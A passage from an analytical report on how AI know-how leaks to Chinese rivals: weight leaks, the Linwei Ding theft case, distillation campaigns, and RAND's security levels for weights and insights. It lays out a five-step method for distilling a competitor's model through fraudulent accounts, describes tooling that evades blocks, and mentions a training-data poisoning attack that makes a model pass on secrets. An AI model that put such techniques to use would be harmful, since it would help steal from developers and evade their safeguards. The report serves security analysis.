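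Benchmarks test a single copy of a model, so they leave out much of what this money buys. One side could be three months behind on a benchmark but much further behind in the total work its models can do.

Epoch AI expects the compute gap to keep Chinese developers from catching up over the next two or three years, but considers the longer run uncertain. The chief executive of Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, has said the gap between China and the United States may be widening.

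### Why a small gap does not identify its cause

A small gap is hard to square with such a large difference in chips. Suppose that a developer's ability depends on its effective compute E, and that

E = C × M × D

where C is compute, M is the efficiency of the developer's methods and D is the saving from distillation. Give the leader C = 10, with M and D both equal to 1, so that E = 10. If the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier example, a rival three months behind has about half as much, or E = 5. If it also has a tenth of the leader's chips, the remaining factor of five has to come from somewhere. Each row of this table produces the same benchmark score.

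| Explanation | C | M | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better methods than the leader's | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Chips that outsiders have not counted | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| A mixture | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |

Any row where M is 1 could involve stolen methods, because a rival that matches the leader's efficiency may have read the published papers, worked the methods out for itself, hired someone who knew them or stolen them. The equation would not apply to a rival that stole the weights. If a rival had tuned its model to the benchmark, the value of E to be explained would be less than 5.

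A rival with a fixed stock of chips and no advantage except the world's general progress in algorithms would not stay three months behind. In the earlier example, such a rival would go from ten months behind to 17 within a year. Since the lag has held steady, the companies just behind the frontier must be growing about as fast as the leaders. The simplest explanation is that they keep getting more chips, and Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap has not changed much. This would explain their growth but not the factor of five.

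Epoch AI considers distillation the most promising candidate and thinks it might reduce the compute needed severalfold, but not enough to close a tenfold gap. The evidence is limited. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of the method. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs, the 32-billion-parameter model kept most of R1's ability, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29% on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 80%.

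Legal imitation can also be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of o1. A short lag therefore doesn't show whether a rival stole a method or reproduced it independently, since either could produce the same lag.

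Counting chips more carefully would narrow the possibilities, but import statistics miss smuggled chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China through Malaysia.

In the autumn of 2026, after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation, no Chinese developer released a flagship model for about two months. The commentator She Zongming reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), whose title asks whether Kimi K3.1 Pro has saved face after two quiet months, that many observers took the silence as confirmation that Chinese progress had depended on distillation all along. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro, which cut the gap on one leading index from 12 points to three. She Zongming considers this the clearest counterexample to the observers' view. Moonshot had already attributed the strength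 of Kimi K3 to its own architectural innovations.

Both readings are uncertain. Two months is a short time between flagship models, so the silence may only reflect scheduling. Moonshot could also have trained K3.1 Pro partly on answers it collected before the defences improved, or found a way past the new defences. An investigator would need account logs, chip purchase records or the training data itself to decide between these explanations.

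## Case records: thefts, leaks and copying through outputs

Court files, company disclosures and government advisories document only a handful of cases since 2023. In two of them, somebody published weights that a developer had shared with a limited group. In another, a Google engineer took thousands of pages of technical documents. The largest accusations come from American companies and agencies, which say Chinese developers have distilled American models through millions of exchanges with them.

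### Weights

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, by sending the weights to researchers, officials and members of civil society whose applications it approved. Early the next month, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023), a user of the message board 4chan called "llamanon" posted the smallest and largest versions as torrents, which let people download files from one another's computers. The leaker did not have to break into Meta's systems, because any of the many outsiders who had received the weights could pass them on.

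Running the leaked model takes far less hardware than training it did. Meta trained the largest version, with 65 billion parameters, on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips for about three weeks. The October 2022 rules kept the A100, among other chips, from China. At two bytes per parameter, the file takes up 130 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of two A100s. Two chips, about a thousandth of the number Meta used, could therefore run the model, though only for a few users at a time.

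US senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that June to ask how Meta had assessed the risk of spam, fraud, malware and harassment. In the accompanying press release, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they complained that Meta's vetting appeared minimal and that the full model was online within days. Meta nevertheless published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, in July for almost anyone to download.

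The second confirmed leak also came through an outsider who was allowed to have the file. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of one of Mistral's older models, leaked by an employee of a customer with early access.

A developer that keeps the file to itself avoids this kind of leak, but it can still lose control over who uses the model. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and restricted access because it considered the model too dangerous for general release. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a handful of people in a private Discord chat, including an Anthropic contractor, gained access on the day of the announcement. The group guessed where the model was using details of Anthropic's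 past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies training data. The group did not get a copy of the weights, which Anthropic could not have recalled, so Anthropic could still cut off its access to the model.

As of early December 2026, the public record contains no confirmed state theft of a frontier model's weights. How reassuring this is depends on how often such a theft would become public. If each theft has a probability q of becoming public, the chance that n independent thefts all stay hidden is (1 − q)ⁿ. For five thefts, that chance is about 3% if q is 50% and about 59% if q is 10%.

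Thefts by states probably seldom become public. LLaMA's leak became known because the leaker wanted everyone to have the file. An intelligence service would want to keep its theft secret, and the victim might not notice it or might choose not to disclose it. The lack of known cases is therefore decent evidence against frequent, careless thefts but very weak evidence against a few careful ones.

*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, identifies the most likely targets as models that developers are still testing or use only for their own research. Outsiders cannot distil these models because they cannot query them. The piece also describes how a thief could steal a large model and then distil it into smaller ones that need fewer chips to run. The developer could not monitor the thief's requests or close their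 accounts. The smaller models would lose some ability, but they would partly get around the shortage of inference chips that otherwise limits a stolen model's value.

### Insights

The best-documented theft of AI know-how is the case of Linwei Ding. Google hired him in 2019 to work on software that helps graphics processors run AI programs efficiently, and the job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about the company's data centres.

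Google logged file transfers, limited sensitive documents to employees who needed them, compared login locations with badge records and restricted the network access of staff travelling to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) describes how Ding got past these controls. Starting in May 2022, he copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those to his personal cloud account. On some dates when he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office entrance so that he would appear to be at work.

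Within weeks of the first upload, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered to make Ding its chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. In one document, the company mentioned experience with Google's "ten-thousand-card" platform and said it only needed to replicate and upgrade the platform.

Google detected a new upload by Ding in early December 2023, more than 18 months after the copying began. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google found the earlier uploads only at the end of the month, when investigators searched his network history after learning that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. By then Ding had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. The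 FBI carried out its first search on 6 January.

Accounts differ on how much material the former Google engineer took. The indictment mentions more than 500 files, while the Justice Department's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026), mentions more than 2,000 pages. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages. The material concerned the design of Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its systems of graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The Justice Department does not list model weights as part of this material.

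In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Ding's lawyers noted in a motion that the jury had found 97 of 112 alleged trade secrets unproven (MLex, *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial*, 2026).

In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions, which required proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The judge found the evidence insufficient, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. This was partly because Ding had made his main uploads by the spring of 2023, while the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from that autumn. The theft convictions stood. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a sentence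 of one year less a day and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (2026).

As The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains, the government proved theft but not a connection to a foreign state. It also did not show that a competitor gained anything. The Wire China reports from the trial that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the files to anyone. The case shows that one employee could take a large number of valuable documents from one of the world's most capable technology companies, and that the company found out mostly because he kept taking them and then promoted himself publicly.

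If a Chinese company had used the material, chip controls would still have limited its value. A chip design needs a manufacturer able to produce it, and the United States also restricts chipmaking equipment. The cluster software would probably have been more useful because it gets more work out of the chips a company already has, but Ding's proposed supercomputer still needed ten thousand processors.

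Early in 2023, one or more hackers also got into an internal OpenAI forum where staff discussed the company's technologies, and stole details about their design. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that OpenAI told its staff and board that April but not the public, which learned of the breach only when the *New York Times* published the story in 2024. The hackers apparently did not reach training data, algorithms or test results, but they could still have taken valuable insights, since some of the most valuable fit into a sentence or two and staff would naturally write them on a forum. OpenAI's long silence is also a reason to expect the public record to be incomplete.

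### Training data for sale

Some know-how leaves the United States through ordinary sales. Developers used to get most of their data by scraping the internet. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, describes a newer industry, with firms worth tens of billions of dollars, that works directly with AI developers to build specialised training data. He says American firms are selling such data to Chinese developers, whose models are improving because of it. He calls this a gap in policy, which has focused on chips, and argues that existing law would let the government stop the sales.

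These sales involve no breach, so better security at OpenAI or Anthropic would not stop them. They may also transfer know-how, because a set of training tasks with worked solutions and grading rules shows which skills somebody thought worth training and how to tell a good answer from a bad one. If a supplier has learned this from its American customers, its Chinese customers could benefit without seeing anyone's confidential files. It is much clearer that the trade exists than how often this happens or how much the purchased data improves Chinese models.

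### How distillation works

Distillation started as a way to shrink models. In the version that Google researchers introduced in 2015, a large "teacher" model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and a smaller "student" learns to assign the same probabilities. Writing p_T for the teacher's probabilities and p_S for the student's, training adjusts the student to make this loss as small as possible:

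L = −Σ p_T(y | x) × log p_S(y | x)

The sum runs over all possible answers y to an input x. If the teacher rates a photograph as 90% likely to show a dog, 9% a wolf and 1% a car, the student learns that dogs look more like wolves than like cars, which it could not learn from the label "dog" alone.

A customer of a commercial chatbot usually sees only the finished text, y*, and not the probabilities behind it. The loss is then simply

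L = −log p_S(y* | x)

This is how developers train a model on any text, except that another model wrote this text. Toner accordingly describes one common use of distillation today as making synthetic training data, which differs from the 2015 method. A company copying a competitor's model would go about it roughly like this:

1. It opens accounts with the competitor, or rents access through a reseller that hides who is asking.
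2. It writes large numbers of prompts aimed at an ability it wants, such as fixing bugs in software.
3. It stores the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them, since a worked solution gives the student more to learn from than a bare result.
4. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the mathematics.
5. It trains its own model on the remaining prompts and answers.

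The teacher can also generate practice problems for reinforcement learning, in which the student tries many solutions and gets a reward for good ones. It can grade the student's attempts too, so the student learns from the grades without copying the teacher's answers.

### The campaigns

The law and security journal Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's interface. When DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

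Anthropic published a more detailed accusation in February 2026. It said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, although Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Grounds for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | Request data that led to specific researchers |
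| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision | Request data that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by software agents, use of tools | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic says it identified them as a group, through their repetitive prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The companies bought access from proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

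Some of the prompts closely match the steps above. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, which produces worked solutions for training. It also had Claude grade answers against a rubric. Moonshot later also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A distiller with working accounts can switch to each new model as soon as it goes on sale, whereas a stolen copy of the earlier model's weights would have been superseded. The episode also suggests that MiniMax did not have Claude's weights, since a company that did would hardly need to buy so many answers. It doesn't show whether an intelligence service might hold the weights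 and keep them from commercial developers.

Anthropic is accusing its own competitors, and it has published its conclusions without the account logs that would let an outsider check them. It also favours the export controls that the accusation helps to justify. But it says that other companies saw the same actors on their platforms, and it would be risky to invent claims as specific as a match to named employees. The campaigns probably took place, though the exact counts are less certain because the proxies mixed in other people's requests.

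DeepSeek's researchers had answered the earlier charge about OpenAI during peer review of their 2025 paper in *Nature*. They told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though its base model, like most others, would have absorbed AI-written text from the web. Their answer does not address Claude and does not rule out a later campaign.

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to Anthropic's list and said that all six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies described software that automatically switches to another route when a developer blocks one, and tests of answer quality meant to detect countermeasures.

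The advisory provides some independent support for Anthropic's account, but the agencies may have based parts of the advisory on the companies' own reports. "Awareness" is also a weaker claim than direction or sponsorship.

### How much ability gets through

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". Toner rates its contribution much lower. Counting exchanges cannot settle this, because the number of answers a company collects is a poor measure of how much its model improves. Controlled experiments give better evidence of that improvement.

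DeepSeek itself ran one of the clearest tests of copying through outputs and described it in its January 2025 paper on R1. It trained two copies of an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. One copy learned to reason by trial and error, through large-scale reinforcement learning, and scored 47% on a demanding mathematics competition. The other learned from about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with the help of R1, and scored 73%. Copying the stronger model worked much better than reinforcement learning on the smaller one, and DeepSeek noted that it also took far less compute.

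Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges are about four times the number of examples in that experiment, and MiniMax's alleged 13 million are about 16 times, so both campaigns were easily large enough to matter. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 could also be enough, because a good set of examples can be much smaller. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, trained a related 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems with reasoning from one of Google's models, and its score on the same competition rose from 27% to 50%.

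Distillation is limited mainly by what the model being trained already knows. The thousand examples mostly taught this model to make better use of the mathematics it had already learned. Gudibande and colleagues (2023) showed this limit in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training small models, including versions of LLaMA, on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters at first found the results competitive with ChatGPT's. More careful tests showed that the imitators had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the examples did not cover well. Using a stronger base model helped much more than adding imitation data.

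The later successes are consistent with this, because they started from much stronger models and concentrated on mathematics and similar subjects, where worked reasoning is especially valuable and wrong answers are easy to discard. DeepSeek also had full access to R1 and its reasoning, while outside customers do not have that access to Claude. DeepSeek's result is probably near the best a distiller can expect.

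The agencies count billions of tokens taken from American models, whereas developers train a base model on trillions. Distillation on this scale can replace a good part of post-training but very little of the expensive pretraining run. A company still needs either the chips for that run or someone else's open weights. The agencies are right to call distillation "core" if they mean the refinement of these models, but they exaggerate if they mean the whole of their development.

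Even a partial transfer matters for the argument about chip controls. These campaigns copied some of Claude's abilities even though Anthropic apparently kept its weights secure throughout.

### The government's response

In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, which CNAS quotes, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy found that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. The office announced steps to help companies defend themselves and to hold the distillers accountable. The administration has also committed to sharing intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

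It had few legal tools for the second aim. Distillation breaks the developers' terms of service, but Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, notes that American law does not explicitly prohibit it. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283), a bill in the House of Representatives, would penalise it. The Secretary of State would identify organisations that extract abilities from American models without permission, and a committee of officials would vote on whether to add them to the Entity List. This is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously on 22 April. Hansen was still urging Congress to enact it on 15 November.

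Hansen concedes that a listed company could open new accounts. Anthropic already refuses Chinese customers and bans the accounts it catches, so a ban on access would change little. A listing could hurt more by cutting the company off from other American products, including the chips that the US government has allowed Chinese buyers to apply for since January 2026. The government would then be using chip controls as a punishment for the leak, though they cannot prevent it.

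## What experts judge it would take to keep weights and insights secret

The few publicly known thefts are poor evidence of how a developer's defences would fare against an intelligence service, which would try to leave no record. Researchers at RAND have therefore asked security specialists and AI company staff what it would take to stop such an attacker, for a 2024 report on weights and a 2026 report on insights. Some company policies and laws now refer to security levels like those in the reports.

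### Five levels for weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security in government and six in the security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialised in insider threats. RAND also collected published accounts of past attacks and held workshops where the experts could challenge one another's estimates.

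RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then listed 38 attack vectors, meaning techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. They range from cracking passwords and bribing staff to tampering with a supplier's equipment and, at the extreme, a military takeover of the site. RAND included a technique if it found evidence that somebody had used it successfully, if several experts vouched for secret cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. Some techniques are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

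The experts scored how feasible each technique was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score roughly represents the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. Success means getting closer to the weights, even if the attacker needs other techniques to finish the theft. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the techniques, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND calls the final scores a "center of mass" of opinion.

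For each technique, RAND then found the weakest class of attacker that scored above 1 and put the defences in the matching security level. Eight techniques scored 1 for the three weakest classes but higher for OC4 or OC5, so the defences against them start at SL4 or SL5. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Typical measures |
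|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets (OC2) | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights on servers only and never on laptops, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or one employee with access | Access only through software that hinders copying, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme |
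| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of the weights even during use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | A completely separate network, formally verified hardware, safeguards equal to those for top-secret material |

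The higher levels rely heavily on redundancy, because a state may know of software flaws that nobody else has reported. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that such a flaw stays unknown to the public for an average of 6.9 years after someone first finds a way to exploit it. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight, so that one unknown flaw does not expose the weights.

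In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and RAND expected developers to need help from the national security community. RAND also defines SL5 more cautiously than the other levels. It says that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most attacks of the corresponding level, but only that someone could plausibly claim this of an SL5 system.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but not on what would stop a state. At the extremes, some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also insisted on limiting access to the weights to a few dozen employees at most, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. But they overwhelmingly agreed on the value of confidential computing, which protects the weights inside the processor while a model is running.

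RAND has better evidence for its list of attack techniques than for its security levels. It found real cases of the vast majority of the techniques, but it had no data on how often each class of attacker succeeds against each set of defences. The claim that SL3 would stop a criminal group with $1 million is therefore the judgment of a few dozen experts. Those experts disagreed most about state attackers, who matter most to the argument about chip controls.

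The scores could be wrong in either direction. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public, so a scale based on known attacks probably understates what states can do. But each score describes the most capable attacker in its class, so it overstates what a typical one can do.

### Insights leak through people

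Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the matching study of insights in July 2026. Twenty experts took part, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely, and the researchers also held eight interviews. The experts judged, yes or no, whether each attack was feasible and whether a company could counter it. The researchers converted the totals into five-point scores, then compared attack with defence to find levels that were too weak or too strong.

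Four participants were security engineers, four led security teams and three specialised in human intelligence, meaning spying through people. Only one had expertise in AI research, so the group was better placed to judge how insights leak than how much the secrecy would slow researchers down.

The study lists 44 attack vectors, of which 38 come from the earlier framework. Most of the six new ones work because a person can see, remember or repeat an insight. They include elicitation (steering a conversation until the other person gives something away), reading a screen over someone's shoulder, surveillance inside or outside the office, and leaks by former employees. In the remaining one, an attacker poisons a model's training data so that the model later collects or passes on secrets.

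The experts rated leaks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including an amateur with $1,000. Such an attacker can exploit the company's own mistakes, such as an employee falling for a fake email or leaving a password exposed. Employees may also give something away in a conference talk or a casual conversation. An AI coding assistant with access to all the company's code might show an employee material from a project that the employee isn't supposed to see.

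The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing research into parts and letting each person see only the parts they need. A spy or a careless employee can then give away only a little. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. Each insight level adds to the corresponding level for weights.

ISL1 adds only a few ordinary precautions, such as software that detects intruders. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it, and the company has a set procedure for departing staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers may already do most of this.

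At ISL3, the company makes the compartments formal, with code names and lists of authorised people. It bans personal devices for AI research, monitors staff for unusual behaviour and restricts use of the clipboard. Clipboard restrictions might have stopped Linwei Ding from copying text out of Google's files into a notes application. A company can still operate more or less normally at this level, as defence contractors already do.

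At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, so an employee working for a foreign government could reach only one area of research. Staff follow strict travel rules, report certain relationships and stop using AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. The company may also plant different false information in different places so that it can trace a leak to its source.

At ISL5, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the company buys equipment for different compartments through separate suppliers. Researchers need a government clearance or an equivalent check. They work on insights only at approved sites, which may include living quarters.

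### Why secrecy costs more for insights

A developer can restrict access to model weights without greatly changing how most employees work, because few of them need to read the whole file. But researchers need to know the insights, and often have to combine ideas from several areas to find new ones. Protecting insights therefore means restricting conversations, documents, travel and hiring.

In *Security*, a talk given in May, Thiergart (2025) argued that the extreme compartmentalisation used in secret US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Thiergart also pointed out that many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens, that government clearances take too long, and that few leading engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants American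 developers to be able to adopt SL5 within three years and has since drafted a standard for it.

Slower research could reduce the lead that secrecy is supposed to protect. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that better methods normally triple a developer's effective compute each year, and that strict compartments cut this to a doubling. After two years, the company's effective compute would have grown fourfold instead of ninefold, leaving it lower by a factor of 2.25. The compartments would be worthwhile only if leaks would have helped its rivals by more than that. No study has measured how much compartmentalisation slows AI research, so the numbers are only illustrative.

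The experts in the 2026 study generally agreed that high-level measures were expensive but necessary against strong attackers, and disagreed on whether the benefits justified the costs. Several participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that physical measures such as soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals were worth the money, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential. A workshop with a different mix of backgrounds might therefore have produced a different ISL4.

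### What level developers have reached

Public estimates of developers' security come from a few individuals and rest largely on private impressions. Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 for weights in December 2024, and thought Google might be at level 3. The main reason was an assumption that about 1,000 employees could work directly with the weights, which makes insider theft hard to prevent. Dean also drew on anonymous polls at AI security workshops, where respondents largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030.

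Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much lower. Thiergart based this on contact with the companies and noted that nobody had stated it publicly.

Other estimates cover much the same range. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a review of companies' claims about their own protections, guesses that OpenAI is slightly above SL2. It finds Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 credible, but finds xAI's claim to withstand motivated non-state thieves very implausible. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice does not reach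 SL5.

The estimates rise from about SL2 at the end of 2024 to about SL3 in 2026. Developers' security has probably improved, but different people made the estimates using different information, which may explain part of the rise.

If these estimates are roughly right, leading developers can stop many criminals and dishonest employees but not a determined state. The United States aims its chip controls chiefly at China, which has very capable intelligence services. The controls may therefore be denying chips to a rival that could steal the finished model instead.

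Even a company that reaches the right level is not safe indefinitely. Dean defines each level as a 95% chance of defeating one attempt, by the matching class of attacker, to steal the weights in under two months. If an attacker made six independent attempts in a year, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

With five such attackers, it would be about 79%. Real attempts are not independent, because a company that catches one attacker can close the same route to others. But a defence that stops 19 out of 20 attempts offers less protection than that rate suggests when there are many attempts and a single success is irreversible.

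Dean thought a fairly amateur effort, such as a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner, might be enough to steal insights. About 1,000 employees at the leading company had broad access to its insights, and many could probably reproduce some from memory.

### What experts would do next

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked experts to rank 68 possible projects in AI security. Interviews with five people helped produce an initial list. Fourteen others, from industry, government and civil society, added to it at a workshop and rated the projects' importance. Seven more estimated how much effort each project would take.

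A national deterrence strategy came first. It would commit the US government to responses such as sanctions if another state stole or sabotaged American AI. Confidential computing came fourth. A secure weight module came eighth once the researchers had merged some related projects. This proposed tamper-resistant device would store the weights and run the model internally.

The order depends heavily on how the researchers converted the ratings. Experts rated importance from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted those ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. They published only averages and standard deviations, but for each of these three projects, just one combination of whole-number ratings produces the published average.

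| Project | Published rank and score | Ratings of 5 | Ratings of 4 | Ratings of 3 | Ratings of 2 | Average on the original scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence strategy | 1st (46.89) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Confidential computing | 4th (42.73) | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Secure weight module | 8th (35.54) | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4.0 |

Four people gave each of the three projects the top rating. Deterrence ranked highest because only nine people rated it, compared with eleven for confidential computing and thirteen for the weight module. On the original scale, confidential computing scores higher than deterrence, which ties with the module. The ranking is therefore good evidence that these experts considered all three important, but very weak evidence that deterrence matters most.

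Gekker and colleagues also estimated cost-effectiveness by dividing importance by effort and by the number of existing projects plus one:

cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing projects + 1))

Confidential computing scored 0.02 and the weight module 0.03, compared with 0.18 for deterrence and 2.29 for the highest-scoring project, a public collection of security guidance. That collection scored only 8.75 for importance. The formula gives higher scores to cheap work that nobody else is doing, so a low score does not mean that a technology would fail to protect the weights. For example, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic are already working on confidential computing, which reduces the estimated value of one more project.

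Some of the researchers disclose that they could profit from their own recommendations. Three work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI developers' security, and two of them founded it and own shares. Irregular staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another researcher co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND gave independent reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to look for bias.

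The disclosure lists auditing, red-teaming (hiring friendly attackers to test defences), security standards and public-private partnerships among the recommendations that could bring Irregular business. Deterrence and the weight module are not on that list, so the conflict matters less for them. Sella Nevo of RAND also worked on all three studies, and Dan Lahav, a co-founder of Irregular, worked on both the 2024 report and the ranking, so agreement between the studies is weaker support than agreement between independent groups would be.

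Gekker and colleagues call for research on whether different assessors reach the same verdict on a company, and whether companies with good scores suffer fewer breaches. This approach still lacks that evidence. Red-teaming could supply some of it for criminals and some state attackers, but they note that no commercial team can fully imitate an OC5 operation, so SL5 will probably remain a matter of expert judgement for longer than the lower levels.

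### What a locked file leaves exposed

The finding that insights are harder to protect than weights is more solid than any particular level, because it depends less on the experts' scores than on how many people have to use the insights every day. Ding's case and the theft from OpenAI's internal forum also fit this finding.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at SL4 and its insights only at ISL2. The weights would then be safe from most state operations, but a criminal group or a dishonest employee could still steal the insights. The more the lead comes from those insights, the more of it this would expose.

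Suppose the leader has c times the rival's compute and secret methods that multiply the value of compute by m. The total gap in effective compute is c × m, and the share of the rival's wait that is due to secret methods is

log m / log(c × m)

With the figures from the earlier example (c = 10 and m = 3), the share is log 3 / log 30, or about 32%.

Now suppose the rival gets more chips and the compute gap shrinks to threefold. The share of the lead due to secret methods rises to log 3 / log 9, or half. This supports the claim that as chips constrain rivals less, more of the remaining lead depends on secrecy, even though the lead shrinks. Securing weights is therefore not enough, because secret methods make up a growing share of the lead and are the part that leaks most easily.

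These shares are probably too high for a rival with very few chips, if Gundlach and colleagues are right that some major methods help less at small scale.

Even imperfect secrecy can be useful for methods that would take rivals years to find, because delaying a leak by a year gives the developer another year's advantage, even if a foreign intelligence service eventually gets the method. ISL3 would not reliably keep out a state, but it could prevent many of the careless disclosures and insider thefts that expose a method early.

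## Engineering work: can the file be held in practice?

The weights of a frontier model form such a large file that moving them out of a building takes time, and engineers have designed several defences around this. Some already run in data centres or have worked in laboratory tests, while the most ambitious exist only as specifications.

### How size helps the defender

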